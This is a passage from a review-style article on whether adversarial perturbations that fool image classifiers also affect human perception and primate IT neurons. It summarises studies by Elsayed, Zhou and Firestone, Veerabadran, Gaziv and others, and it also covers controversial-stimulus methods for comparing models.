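People also did worse with the unflipped perturbations. In the cat-and-dog sessions, 29 of 35 people were less accurate on pictures with these perturbations than on clean ones, and 22 of 35 were less accurate than on pictures with flipped perturbations. The corresponding counts were 19 and 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 21 and 23 of 32 for broccoli and cabbage. In a later analysis of this experiment, Veerabadran and colleagues estimated that the unflipped perturbations raised the error rate by an average of 4 to 9 percentage points (95% interval) compared with the flipped ones.

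A perturbation might cause extra errors just by making a dog harder to recognise, without making it look more like a cat. Elsayed and colleagues therefore included trials on which both answers were wrong. In a cat-or-dog session, an aeroplane might appear with a perturbation towards "dog", this time with a budget of 40. If the perturbation only spoiled the picture, people would choose "dog" half the time. In all three kinds of session, people chose the perturbation's target significantly more than half the time, and the effect was strongest with spiders and snakes. The bias was clear when people answered quickly but not significant when they answered slowly.

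With no time limit, people generally chose the original category. Elsayed and colleagues suggested that feedback between brain areas might correct a mistaken first impression. They also raised the possibility that people remain vulnerable to some perturbations even with plenty of time, but that networks without feedback are unsuitable for finding them.

Later evidence counts against part of the reason for using brief glimpses, the belief that they make human vision more like a network that processes a picture in a single pass. Klein, Brendel and Wichmann (2026), in *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing*, showed people pictures for between 8.3 and 267 milliseconds, many of them blurred or noisy, and compared people's mistakes with those of ten networks. If a glimpse made people more like networks, the two should have failed on more of the same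 pictures at short exposures. On a scale where 0 means no more overlap than chance, the overlap never rose above 0.4, the value already known from longer exposures.

Klein and colleagues did not test adversarial perturbations, and their result does not remove the practical reason for showing images briefly. People almost never misname a clear photograph of a dog when they can look at it for as long as they like, so an experiment without time pressure produces few errors that could reveal a small influence.

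### Guessing what the machine said

Elsayed and colleagues designed their images with human vision in mind. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, used images that other researchers had made purely to fool machines, and asked people to guess how the machine had labeled them. Many were *fooling images*, patterns that look meaningless to people but are classified by a network, with high confidence, as a familiar object. For example, AlexNet classified a round golden blob as a bagel.

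In the first experiment, people saw 48 such patterns and chose between AlexNet's label and a label belonging to one of the other patterns. They agreed with the network 74% of the time, and 98% of them did better than chance. Seven more experiments made the choice harder or changed the kind of image. In one, participants answered "What is this?" from a list of 48 labels instead of guessing what a machine would say. Each experiment had 161 to 368 participants after exclusions, and in every one at least 81% of them agreed with the machine more often than chance.

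Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that this way of counting is a poor measure of how much people agree with the machine. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone who matched the machine's label on two or more of the 48 images as agreeing with it, plus half of those who matched exactly once. A person could therefore count as agreeing after choosing a different label for 46 of the images. A blindfolded person picking one of 48 labels at random for each image would have about a 37% chance of matching exactly once and about a 26% chance of matching twice or more, so about 45% of blindfolded participants would count as agreeing.

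The average share of images on which people chose the machine's label is more informative. The table shows Zhou and Firestone's figures next to the averages Dujmović and colleagues calculated from the same data.

| Images | Options | People above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling patterns | machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling patterns | machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
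| Fooling patterns | 48 labels, guess the machine's | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Fooling patterns | 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Patterns like television static | 8 images for each label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | the 9 other digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch in one corner | machine's label or a random one | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
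| 3D objects with altered surfaces | machine's label or a random one | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

Both sets of figures are correct. People reliably agree with the machine more often than chance, as Zhou and Firestone said, but when people had 48 labels to choose from, they chose a different label from the machine's about nine times out of ten. None of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments matched the machine on as many as half the images.

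Much of the agreement also came from a few images. One of the patterns that AlexNet labelled a chain-link fence does look like one. Others resemble their label more loosely, such as the "computer keyboard", which has repeated rectangles. Agreement was at chance or below on 21 of the 48 patterns, and for at least three-quarters of the 48, the label people chose most often was not the machine's. Dujmović and colleagues concluded that people were mostly making educated guesses, using a colour or a curve to rule out unlikely labels.

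They tested this idea by showing people ten of the patterns with four labels for each and varying the alternatives to the network's label. One group of 100 people saw the network's label with three random ones and chose the network's 49.8% of the time. Another 100 saw it with three labels that the researchers had picked for objects sharing some obvious feature with the pattern. For a glowing orange curve that the network called a volcano, the alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. This group chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, and chance was 25%. The network, choosing among 1,000 labels, had been more than 99% confident about each pattern.

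The choice of image mattered just as much. Each of the ten labels had five fooling patterns, and a separate group of 100 people picked the one most like the label and the one least like it. When the alternative labels were random, people's agreement with the network was well above 25% for the best patterns and significantly below it for the worst, although the network was equally confident about both. If people and the network shared even a few categories, people should have recognised every pattern in those categories.

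Some kinds of image produced no agreement between people and networks. Dujmović and colleagues made static-like images that fooled AlexNet and ResNet18, then asked people which of three images contained a named object. People answered at chance, and no single image did significantly better. By contrast, people had matched all eight of Zhou and Firestone's static images to the right label more often than chance. Another experiment used 20 patterns that fooled at least nine of ten networks. Any two networks gave the same label more than 90% of the time, but a person choosing among tempting alternative labels matched a network only about 10% of the time.

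These results rule out any general claim that people classify adversarial images as machines do, but the 28.5% figure may still reflect some agreement, even though it appears to show none. The researchers chose the three competing labels because they suited the picture, so if people pick the machine's label as often as each of those, it suits the picture about as well. The machine's label looks better against random alternatives than against hand-picked ones, so neither experiment gives a rate of agreement that would hold for other lists of options.

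Zhou and Firestone did not claim that people recognised the objects. They suggested that the patterns resemble bagels and pinwheels in the way a cloud can look like a dog without looking as if it *is* a dog. A classifier cannot make this distinction because it must always choose a label from its list. They also doubted that people could detect the network's answer in the most famous kind of adversarial example, where a faint change across a whole photograph makes a network call a panda a gibbon. Unlike the fooling patterns, which have no obvious identity, the photograph still clearly shows a panda, and this competes with the machine's label.

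### Two versions of one photograph

Veerabadran and colleagues set out to test people with perturbations of that fainter kind. Their Experiment 1 is the brief-exposure experiment that Elsayed and colleagues had already published, so it is not an independent replication. They point out that its perturbation budget of 32 is larger than usual in attacks on networks, and that the perturbation may have hidden the features that distinguish a dog from a cat, which a flipped perturbation would leave visible. A follow-up suggests that this masking may explain some of the effect. Given unlimited time to look at the cat and dog pictures, 50 people still misclassified 13.5% of those with the original perturbation, compared with 8.9% of those with the flipped one.

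In the next three experiments, people saw two versions of the same photograph side by side, for as long as they liked, and answered a question such as "Which image looks more cat-like?" Both versions showed the same original object, so it could not favour either one. The researchers computed the perturbations against six networks at budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16. Experiments 2 and 4 had 389 participants each and Experiment 3 had 396. Each participant answered 96 questions, plus eight attention checks with obvious answers.

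In Experiment 2, the photograph showed the target object. For a picture of a cat, one perturbation raised the networks' score for "cat" and another lowered it. Asking people which version looks more like a cat is a natural task, but a perturbation might make the cat look more cat-like just by sharpening the picture.

Experiment 3 used two versions of photographs of other things, one with a perturbation towards "cat" and one with the same perturbation flipped from left to right. This is a stricter control than turning the perturbation upside down, because the left and right sides of a photograph tend to be more alike than the top and bottom. The two perturbations had identical statistics, but the unflipped version looked more distorted, so people who saw no cat in either picture might have chosen the more distorted one. In a separate check, the researchers found that distortion did not explain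 the choices.

Experiment 4 dealt with the same problem by changing the question. People saw two versions of an image, such as an omelette, with one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks of trials they chose the more cat-like version, and in others the more truck-like one. Someone who always picks the more distorted version will agree with the networks on one question and disagree on the other, averaging 50% agreement. People can only exceed 50% if their choices depend on the question. But asking which omelette is more cat-like makes little sense, and people may interpret the question in different ways.

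In all three experiments, people chose the network-favoured version more than half the time. The average bias was 3 to 5 percentage points above chance in Experiment 2 and 5 to 7 points in Experiments 3 and 4 (95% intervals). The bias grew with the perturbation budget and appeared for every target category. It was statistically significant in each experiment even at a budget of 2.

The effect at that budget is tiny. In Experiment 4, people made the choice that the perturbation favoured on 52% of trials, compared with 85.3% for a network that was not used to make the images. If the perturbation determines the answer on some trials and the rest are pure guesses, it determines people's answers on 4% of trials (4% plus half of the remaining 96% is 52%) and the network's on about 71%. Veerabadran and colleagues attribute a little of this gap to inattentive participants, but most of it to real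 differences between people and networks.

The 2-point bias was detectable only because hundreds of people took part. Each person answered about 24 questions at each budget, and luck alone would typically move a score over 24 guesses by ten points in either direction. The bias does not seem to come from a handful of odd pictures, since in Experiment 4 the effect varied smoothly across pictures in almost every condition. But the networks poorly predicted which pictures would sway people most. The correlation between people's bias on each picture and that of a network outside the original six was between 0.13 and 0.29.

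I find that these controls, taken together, make a real bias hard to dispute.

 Each experiment has its own alternative explanation, but no single one covers all three.

### Edges and shape

Elsayed and colleagues had suspected that blurring the networks' input the way an eye does was important for influencing people. Veerabadran and colleagues kept the blurring layer but did not detect a reliably strong benefit from it. They then compared convolutional networks with vision transformers trained on the same photographs to test whether the type of network matters.

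In a version of Experiment 4, perturbations from both types of network biased people in the expected direction, with 51.5% agreement for convolutional networks and 52.5% for transformers. The difference between the two was not significant. In Experiment 5, 396 people saw pairs of pictures perturbed towards the same target with a budget of 16, one using each type of network, and chose the more target-like picture. They chose the transformers' version 10 to 13 percentage points more often than chance.

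Veerabadran and colleagues link this preference to shape. On pictures whose shape and texture suggest different objects, the transformer classified by shape somewhat more often than the convolutional network did (46.9% against 41.7%). An edge detector also found more edges in the transformers' perturbations than in the convolutional networks', and these edges tended to follow the outlines in the photograph. On individual pairs, people tended to prefer the version whose perturbation had more edges, although the correlation was only 0.16.

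This makes shape a plausible part of the explanation, but Experiment 5 lacks the safeguard of Experiment 4. Participants answered only one question about each pair, so a general preference for the picture with the more visible structure would produce the same result. The researchers ruled out differences in overall brightness and contrast, but that doesn't rule out such a preference. Their broader conclusion is better supported. Two very different network designs both produce perturbations that sway people, so the shared sensitivity probably comes from patterns in natural images that people and networks both detect, rather than from a close resemblance between a network's wiring and the brain's.

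### Does the picture look any different?

The results of these experiments suggest that the perturbations biased people's choices, but there is no sign that people saw a different object, such as a cat instead of an omelette. In *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (2024), Elsayed and Mozer, two of the researchers, write that participants typically felt their choices were arbitrary. When people had to classify single perturbed pictures, they made few errors, even at a budget of 16.

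Elsayed and Mozer suggest that the brain responds to a hint of cat too weak for people to be aware of. That is possible, but the experiments measured choices, not awareness. A participant might also have consciously noticed a faint curve like the edge of an ear and used it because there was nothing better to go on, much as people can find a dog in a cloud when asked to.

In the detection survey, Redgrave and Czajka's participants did poorly at spotting perturbations with a budget of 2, the same budget at which Veerabadran and colleagues still found a bias. Perturbations that people would overlook in a single picture may therefore still influence their choices. But the two results are only loosely comparable, because the studies used different photographs and attacks, and because it is easier to tell two versions apart side by side than to judge one picture alone. A firmer answer would require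 the same people to do both tasks with the same pictures.

Some evidence suggests larger effects. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that images from common attacks lead people to give the wrong label, whereas Elsayed and colleagues found that this did not happen when people had enough time. One participant described part of the object blurring into the background. Such a change affects what people can make out, but it may do so by hiding the original object rather than by making it resemble the network's answer.

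When people give a perturbed picture a different label, it is not always clear that they are mistaken. Elsayed and colleagues could say that they had fooled people in a hurry because people with more time gave the original label. If people still give a different label after looking carefully, experimenters can't make that comparison, and the perturbation may have turned the picture into a picture of something else. This problem is greater with adversarially trained networks, because images optimised to change their classifications also influence people's, as Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) note in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*.

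## Can adversarially trained networks find small changes that alter what people see?

Perturbations computed with ordinary networks shift people's choices by a few percentage points. Researchers can use adversarially trained networks to find perturbations that make most people name a different object, but these are larger than the ones that fool ordinary networks.

### Nine categories, one picture at a time

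In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used photographs from nine broad categories: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. They used four versions of ResNet50 to search for perturbations. One had ordinary training, and the other three had adversarial training with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10, on pixel values from 0 to 1.

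The researchers made untargeted perturbations, which this section calls *disruptions*, and targeted ones aimed at each of the other eight categories. After each step of gradient descent, the program shrank any perturbation that exceeded the budget. For example, a two-pixel change of (0.24, 0.32) has a length of 0.4, so with a budget of 0.3 the program would scale it down to (0.18, 0.24).

The 119 participants, recruited online, saw one picture at a time for 200 milliseconds, without the original for comparison. They then chose among nine buttons with no time limit. To allow for inattention, the researchers mixed in trials with a plain blue circle or triangle. If someone answers at random on a share γ of trials and otherwise chooses a category with probability p, the measured probability of choosing it is p(1 − γ) + γ/9, which can be solved for p. The correction was small because γ averaged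 4.9%.

The network trained with a budget of 3 was the most effective guide. When researchers used it to disrupt images with a perturbation budget of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original category. The ordinary network's perturbations had almost no effect at the same budget. With targeted perturbations from the robust network, people chose the target category about 60% of the time.

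People misclassified 11.6% of the unaltered pictures, so each wrong category received about 1.5% of the answers on average. This is a better baseline than the 11% expected from random guessing, because people rarely guess at random when they see a clear photograph. The rise from 1.5% to 60% is far larger than any bias found with ordinary networks.

The effect also occurred with images outside the original set. The success rate was 51% for pictures of the same categories from another source, 55% for miscellaneous photographs and 70% for random noise, although the pictures made from noise were often unconvincing. The method also worked, though somewhat less well, for targets outside the nine categories, such as koala and octopus. For these, the researchers averaged the network's activations for 60 photographs of the new animal and searched for a perturbation that brought the picture's activations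 close to that average.

The effect also did not depend on brief viewing. In the supplement to the published version, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, the researchers report that people shown disruptions with a budget of 20 named the wrong category about as often after viewing them for 800 milliseconds as for 200.

These results come much closer than the earlier ones to showing that people see a different object. The 60% figure is better evidence than the 90% figure, because a disruption can succeed just by making the original animal unrecognisable. But participants had to pick one of nine animals even if they saw a confusing mixture, and they were not asked to describe the pictures in their own words.

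### Comparing people with a second network

The search can exploit any peculiarity of the guide network, but not those of a person. For a fairer comparison, Gaziv and colleagues trained a *surrogate* for each guide, a second ResNet50 with the same kind of training but different random starting weights. They tested the surrogate on the same pictures that people saw.

The ordinary surrogate made many errors on the ordinary network's perturbations, while people made hardly any more than usual. The gap between the surrogate and people was much smaller with the robust network trained at 3. People needed a perturbation about twice as large as the surrogate did to be disrupted at the same rate.

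This does not necessarily mean that people are twice as robust. Suppose the score for "cat" depends on three pixels, with weights (3, 4, 0) in the guide, (4, 3, 0) in the surrogate and (0, 4, 3) in a person. Each set of weights has length 5, so a perturbation of length 1 in a system's best direction raises that system's score by 5. The guide's best direction, (0.6, 0.8, 0), raises the guide's score by 5, the surrogate's by 4.8 and the person's by only 3.2. The person would need a perturbation 1.5 times as long in this direction to match the surrogate, although all three are equally sensitive.

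Gaziv and colleagues describe their figures as lower bounds on how much perturbations of a given size can affect people. A better model of human vision might find smaller changes that work. Even though these perturbations work on people, robust networks may not draw the same category boundaries as people do, since Reznik and colleagues found that such networks agree with people only at chance on images designed to expose their disagreements.

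### How small is a budget of 30?

A 224 by 224 colour picture has 150,528 pixel values. If a perturbation with an L2 length of 30 changes them all equally, each changes by 30/√150,528, or about 0.077 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about 20 levels on the scale from 0 to 255. Changing every value by 8 levels, the usual L-infinity budget, gives an L2 length of only 12.2. Redgrave and Czajka's participants spotted over 80% of perturbations with a budget of 8, so people would almost certainly notice most perturbations of length 30.

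Gaziv and colleagues call the budget of 30 low because two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, more than four times as far, and because random noise of length 30 barely affects recognition. The error rate was 13.4% with the noise and 11.6% on clean pictures, so visible grain alone can't explain why people changed their answers.

However, tolerance of random noise is a poor guide to tolerance of a carefully chosen change. In a space with 150,528 dimensions, random noise of length 30 typically moves a picture only about 0.077 units along any particular direction. To move it 30 units in that direction, the noise would typically need a length of more than 11,000, but no two pictures of this size can be more than 388 apart.

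An L2 budget can also be concentrated in one part of the picture. Turning one pixel from black to white is a change of length √3, or 1.73, so a budget of 30 is enough to do this to 300 pixels, a patch about 17 by 17. A change half as strong could cover 1,200 pixels. This is enough to draw a small object, and in Tramèr and colleagues' example a change of length 19 replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) had warned in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* that with a budget above about 20, anyone can fool people by pasting in an object, without a model of vision. Lee and DiCarlo worked on both that paper and the 2023 experiment.

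The 2023 experiment included a related control, in which researchers blended each picture towards a randomly chosen photograph of the target category until the change reached the budget. At budgets up to 30, this did not make people choose the target more often. But the control is weak, because a blend covers less than a quarter of the distance to a typical photograph and uses much of the budget on the background. A stronger test would search a large collection of cut-out objects for one that fits the picture with the least change.

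Perturbations from the robust network also had some effect at smaller budgets. People began to choose the target more than 10% of the time at a budget of about 9, which changes each value by 6 levels on average. Perturbations of the usual size can therefore alter some answers, but the striking results come from larger ones.

### Making human faces look like monkey faces

In an earlier study, *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation* (2020), Yuan, Xiao and colleagues compared how altered pictures affected monkeys' neurons and people's judgements. They recorded from two macaques' inferior temporal cortex (IT), in regions where neurons respond strongly to faces. People recruited online categorised the same pictures, with at least a second to look at each.

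The researchers altered human faces to resemble monkey faces, monkey faces to resemble human faces, and patches of noise to resemble human faces. They compared several methods, from simple blending to attacks on 14 networks at once. One method used a network fitted to the responses of 22 neurons in one of the monkeys. This method searched for a picture that would produce the same pattern of responses those neurons gave to monkey faces.

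Turning human faces into monkey faces was the hardest task. At the largest perturbation, people classified 64% of the pictures from the neuron-based method as monkey faces, significantly more than with blending. A classifier applied to the neurons' responses labelled only 19% of these pictures as monkey faces. The best method on this neural measure reached 21%, but turning its perturbations upside down still gave 16%, so it is unclear how much the intended change mattered.

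Blending worked best for the other two tasks. This is less surprising, since people are quick to see faces, even a faint one on a patch of noise. The perturbations designed to fool the 14 networks had almost no effect on either the neurons or people.

People misclassified half of the human faces when the researchers changed the images by a mean squared error of about 750 on the 0-to-255 scale. The networks did so at only 2.1. Yuan and colleagues describe the networks' thresholds as more than 100 times lower, but squaring exaggerates the difference. The square roots are about 27 and 1.4 levels, a ratio of about 19. Even that ratio probably overstates the difference in robustness, because the researchers could calculate the best perturbations for the networks but not for people.

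### Neurons that respond to tiny changes

Guo and colleagues studied much smaller perturbations. They recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's IT, each covering a few neighbouring neurons, and first modelled the sites with a robust ResNet50. Over six days, they computed perturbations that the model predicted would change each site's response, showed them to the monkey, and retrained the model on the results. At the smallest budget, the perturbations on the last day had 2.7 times the effect of those on the second.

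For each site, they divided the change in response by the standard deviation of that site's responses to ordinary photographs, so that they could compare a neuron's firing rate with a network unit's activation. The IT sites were about a tenth as sensitive as units near the end of an ordinary ResNet50, but slightly more sensitive than the corresponding units in two robust networks. The sites may be even more sensitive than measured, because the researchers attacked the network units directly but had to rely on an imperfect model to attack the neurons.

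Each site responded strongly to some categories of object and weakly to others. A perturbation with an average length of only 4 raised a site's response to a picture in a weak category to the level of its response to a strong one. At a length of 10, the sites averaged 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the categories that normally drew their strongest responses, yet the perturbed pictures usually looked nothing like those categories.

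People could barely detect the smallest perturbations. Fifty people saw two pictures in quick succession and said whether they were identical. With a perturbation of length 1, they were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The sizes are easier to compare on one scale. The conversions in the table are for a 224 by 224 colour picture.

| L2 length | Average change (levels out of 255) | Finding or reference point |
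|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | people detect the change at about chance |
| 4 | 2.6 | an IT site responds to a weak category as if to a strong one |
| 9 | 6 | people start to choose a robust network's target |
| 12 | 8 | the most that an L-infinity budget of 8 allows |
| 30 | 20 | people choose the target about 60% of the time |
| 42 | 27 | people call half of the altered human faces monkey faces |

Using a robust network mattered for neurons as well as for people. *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons*, a conference abstract, reports that an ordinary ResNet50 and a robust one predicted IT responses to natural photographs almost equally well, but that images made with the robust network controlled the neurons' firing far more precisely. *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* cites earlier experiments as finding that networks that control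 neurons poorly tend to make fine-grained changes, to which neurons respond less.

*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (McNeal and Ratan Murty, 2025) reports a similar difference in networks fitted to existing brain scans of four people looking at photographs. Perturbations of length 5, which people could not detect in a pilot experiment, drastically changed the brain responses that ordinary networks predicted but changed robust networks' predictions much less. Perturbations made with one ordinary network often failed to affect another. Nobody scanned people while they looked at the perturbed pictures, so these results reveal instability in the models but do not test whether the brain responds as the robust ones predict.

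### Sensitive neurons and stable answers

Guo and colleagues point out that people keep recognising objects even though neurons in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, which supports object recognition, react so strongly to tiny changes, which seems paradoxical. They suggest that human recognition may be less robust than it seems, or that the brain may correct the errors, either across the whole population of IT neurons or in a later area.

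The 2023 experiment partly supports the first answer, since people do judge pictures differently when a robust network guides the perturbation. But changing most people's judgements takes a much larger perturbation than reversing a neural site's preferences. The comparison is rough, because one experiment measured monkeys' neurons and the other measured people's judgements, but it leaves a gap for the second answer to explain.

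One possibility is that later stages do not respond to many of the changes in IT. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues, 2025) reports an attempt to raise the activity of chosen IT sites in three macaques without changing the activity of the other recorded sites. The researchers recorded responses to natural photographs on the first day, fitted a robust network to them overnight, and tested its perturbations on the second day. In one group of seven sites, three targets rose by averages of 5.4, 3.8 and 3.5 standard deviations, while the other sites usually changed little.

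The altered pictures looked almost the same as the originals to the researchers, who suggest that many different states of IT may correspond to similar percepts. A later stage would then project those states onto the same point. Suppose a later stage averages the responses of 100 neurons. If a perturbation raises one response by 5 standard deviations and leaves the other 99 unchanged, the average rises by only 0.05 standard deviations. Changing the category would require moving many neurons in a consistent direction, which should be harder with a small perturbation.

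This would explain the paradox, but the evidence is incomplete. The researchers did not test whether the monkeys or people could tell the pictures apart, and in most experiments they recorded from about ten sites in an area with roughly 10 million neurons. The perturbations may have changed the activity of many neurons they did not record.

Noise in the brain may also help. A real neuron responds a little differently each time the same picture appears. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) reports that adding such variability to artificial networks makes them more robust, partly because their responses to clean and perturbed stimuli then overlap. The variability could hide slight shifts in a neuron's response, but it less convincingly explains shifts as large as the difference between a site's responses to its weakest and strongest categories.

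### When people make the same mistake as the network

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) questions the usual assumption in robustness tests that an L-infinity perturbation of up to 8 levels leaves the correct label unchanged. Under this assumption, a test counts an error if the perturbation changes the network's answer.

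A *multi-resolution self-ensemble* is a network that receives a picture at several resolutions and combines predictions from many of its own layers. This is meant to make it hard for one small perturbation to fool them all. In 2024, Jie Zhang and colleagues reported an attack that reduced the accuracy of this defence to almost zero. Fort found a mistake in their code. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round applied the 8-level limit to changes from the previous round's picture instead of the original. The perturbation could therefore grow to about 16 levels in the second round and to as much as 160 by the last. Zhang and Florian Tramèr, the senior author, acknowledged the error.

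Fort ran a preliminary test of a stronger version of the defence on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. It kept more than 20% accuracy when he limited the total change to 8 levels. Some of the successful attacks also seemed to change what people saw. In November 2024, Fort showed a lecture audience two of these altered pictures with a short list of possible labels. The attacks had changed the network's answer from "house" to "road" for one picture and from "sea" to "mountain" for the other, and the audience mostly agreed with the new answers.

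Two selected pictures and an informal vote with no published counts are weak evidence about how often this happens. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* estimates the frequency for one robust network. The researchers attacked the network with changes of up to 8 levels to the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten classes, and it got 2,629 wrong. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, then tried to label those 2,629 pictures.

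The researchers counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one of the three people did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures no longer fitted their labels. In about 280 of these (39%), most of the people made the same wrong choice as the network. The rest showed no clear object. The exact numbers are uncertain with so few raters. Some of the pictures may also have been hard to recognise before the attack, although people's accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked pictures than on the unaltered versions.

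A perfect score is the wrong goal if the test keeps the old labels, because a network would have to keep calling a picture a horse after people had stopped seeing one. This is the excessive invariance that Tramèr and colleagues found in networks trained to resist large changes. The researchers propose dropping the invalid pictures from the test, which would raise their network's score from 73.7% to 79.5% because it classified 7,371 of the remaining 9,273 pictures correctly.

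Dropping the pictures in which people no longer recognise the original object treats two different cases alike. If people see a road and the network classifies the picture as a road, its answer matches human judgement and should arguably count as correct. If people can't make out any object, a confident answer from the network is still questionable. Scoring each answer against what people say about the altered picture would separate these cases, but it would require new human judgements for every network, because an attack produces different pictures for each one. By the researchers' rule, people could still recognise the original object in 1,902 of the network's 2,629 failures (72%), and those remain errors.

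## How can images be designed to set two models apart?

Good models give the same answers to nearly all ordinary pictures, which makes these pictures poor tests for choosing between models. Two digit classifiers that are each right on 99% of test images must both be right on at least 98%, and people's answers to those images fit both models equally well. Some researchers therefore compute images on which the models disagree and ask people only about those.

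### Holding one model's response fixed

Wang and Simoncelli (2008), in *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition*, introduced their method with two simple models of how strongly a bright square of luminance L2 stands out from a darker background of luminance L1. One model defines perceived contrast as the difference, L2 − L1, and the other divides that difference by the background luminance, giving (L2 − L1)/L1.

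Suppose a screen can show luminances from 10 to 100, and the starting image has a background of 20 and a square of 40. The difference is 20, and the ratio of that difference to the background is 1. If the difference stays at 20, the ratio can rise to 2, with background and square luminances of (10, 30), or fall to 0.25, with (80, 100). If the ratio stays at 1, the difference can fall to 10, with (10, 20), or rise to 50, with (50, 100). A person then compares the two images in each pair. If (10, 30) clearly has more contrast than (80, 100), the difference model is wrong, because it predicts equal contrast. If (10, 20) and (50, 100) seem to have equal contrast, the ratio model's prediction holds for a pair chosen to make it fail.

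If a model's whole response to an image is a single number, two images with the same number are metamers of that model. Among these metamers, the pair to test is the one that should look most different if the second model is right.

Wang and Simoncelli then compared two measures of how badly a distorted photograph differs from the original. Mean squared error averages the squared differences between pixel values. The structural similarity index (SSIM), which both researchers had helped to devise, compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches. The search starts from a photograph with added noise and needs steps that change one measure but not the other. If g1 and g2 are the gradients of the two measures, the step that changes the second while holding the first is in the direction

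g2 − (g2·g1 / g1·g1) g1.

With g1 = (1, 1) and g2 = (3, 1), this gives (3, 1) − 2(1, 1) = (1, −1). The two pixels change by opposite amounts, so the first measure stays the same. The gradients change from point to point, so the program corrects any small drift in the first measure after each step.

Five people, one of them an author, judged 200 pairs of images made from ten photographs at ten noise levels. For each pair, they also saw the original and chose the image of better quality, with no time limit. At low noise levels they did no better than chance, whether the two images had the same mean squared error or the same SSIM. At higher levels, they could easily pick the better image when the mean squared error was equal, but did much worse when the SSIM was equal. Wang and Simoncelli concluded that SSIM is the better measure. But the images with equal SSIM did not all look equally good.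 At high noise levels people disagreed about which was better, and averaging their answers partly hides this disagreement.

As in other metamer experiments, a failure to see a difference proves little. In this case, the search may have stopped before it reached the most revealing pair. Both models can also fail. *Group Maximum Differentiation Competition*, by Ma, Duanmu and colleagues, extended the method to groups of models. *I Am Going MAD* (2020) applied the idea to image classifiers by searching a large collection of unlabelled photographs for ones the classifiers disagreed on.

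### Images that two classifiers label differently

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, push two classifiers in opposite directions with a single image. To make model A see a 7 and model B see a 3, the search starts from noise and raises the smallest of four numbers:

- the probability of a 7 according to A;
- 1 minus the probability of a 3 according to A;
- the probability of a 3 according to B;
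- 1 minus the probability of a 7 according to B.

If model A gives 0.9 for a 7 and 0.1 for a 3, while model B gives 0.8 for a 3 and 0.2 for a 7, the four numbers are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, and the score is the lowest, 0.8. Golan and colleagues counted an image as controversial if it scored 0.75 or above. If both models gave 0.9 for a 7 and 0.1 for a 3, the score would be only 0.1.

The two models disagree about each image, so at least one must be wrong whichever label people choose. Unlike an adversarial test, this test therefore needs no perturbation budget and doesn't have to assume that the correct label stays the same.

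In the first experiment, 30 people judged 720 controversial images made from every pairing of nine digit classifiers, along with 100 ordinary handwritten digits. For each image, they rated how likely each of the ten digits was to be present. Golan and colleagues then correlated each model's probabilities with each person's ratings.

Most of the models were *discriminative*: they learn only to map images to labels. When two of these disagreed, the image usually looked meaningless to people, which counts against both models. The best model overall was *generative*. It has a separate network for each digit, trained on what pictures of that digit look like, and it chooses the digit whose network best accounts for the image. When this model disagreed with a discriminative one, people almost always saw the digit that the generative model had detected.

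The second experiment used seven models that sort small colour photographs into ten classes. Two groups of 30 people each judged 420 controversial images and 60 ordinary ones. The best model overall was a hybrid that learns both to label images and to estimate how likely an image is. In both experiments, other people's average ratings predicted a person's ratings significantly better than any model did.

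In the Zuckerman Institute interview *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models*, Kriegeskorte concludes that generative computations play an important role in visual recognition. The results for digits support this better than the results for photographs. On the controversial photographs alone, the hybrid did not differ significantly from two discriminative networks with adversarial training. On ordinary images alone, a discriminative model did best in both experiments. Golan and colleagues tested only one trained copy of each model, so some of the disagreements may reflect quirks of those copies.

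### Robust networks against each other

Reznik and colleagues used controversial images to compare four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional and two transformers. Images computed directly from noise often show nothing people can recognize, so they have no correct label. To avoid this, the researchers searched only among pictures that an image generator could produce. They made 1,008 images from eight classes, such as lion, race car and tailed frog. For each image, ten people chose between the labels given by the two networks being compared.

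The four networks matched people's answers 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the images made with them. The design forces the average to be about 50%, because the two networks behind each image always choose opposite labels and exactly one of them matches each answer. The scores are still informative because a network with humanlike categories would have scored far above 50% and brought the others' average below it, and none did. People were not answering randomly, since the majority answer among the other participants matched theirs at least 85% of the time.

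The researchers also tested 17 robust networks that they had not used to make the images, which gives a fairer measure of the gap. These networks agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Robust networks therefore agree with people fairly often even on these difficult images, but clearly less often than people agree with each other.

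### Faces and sounds

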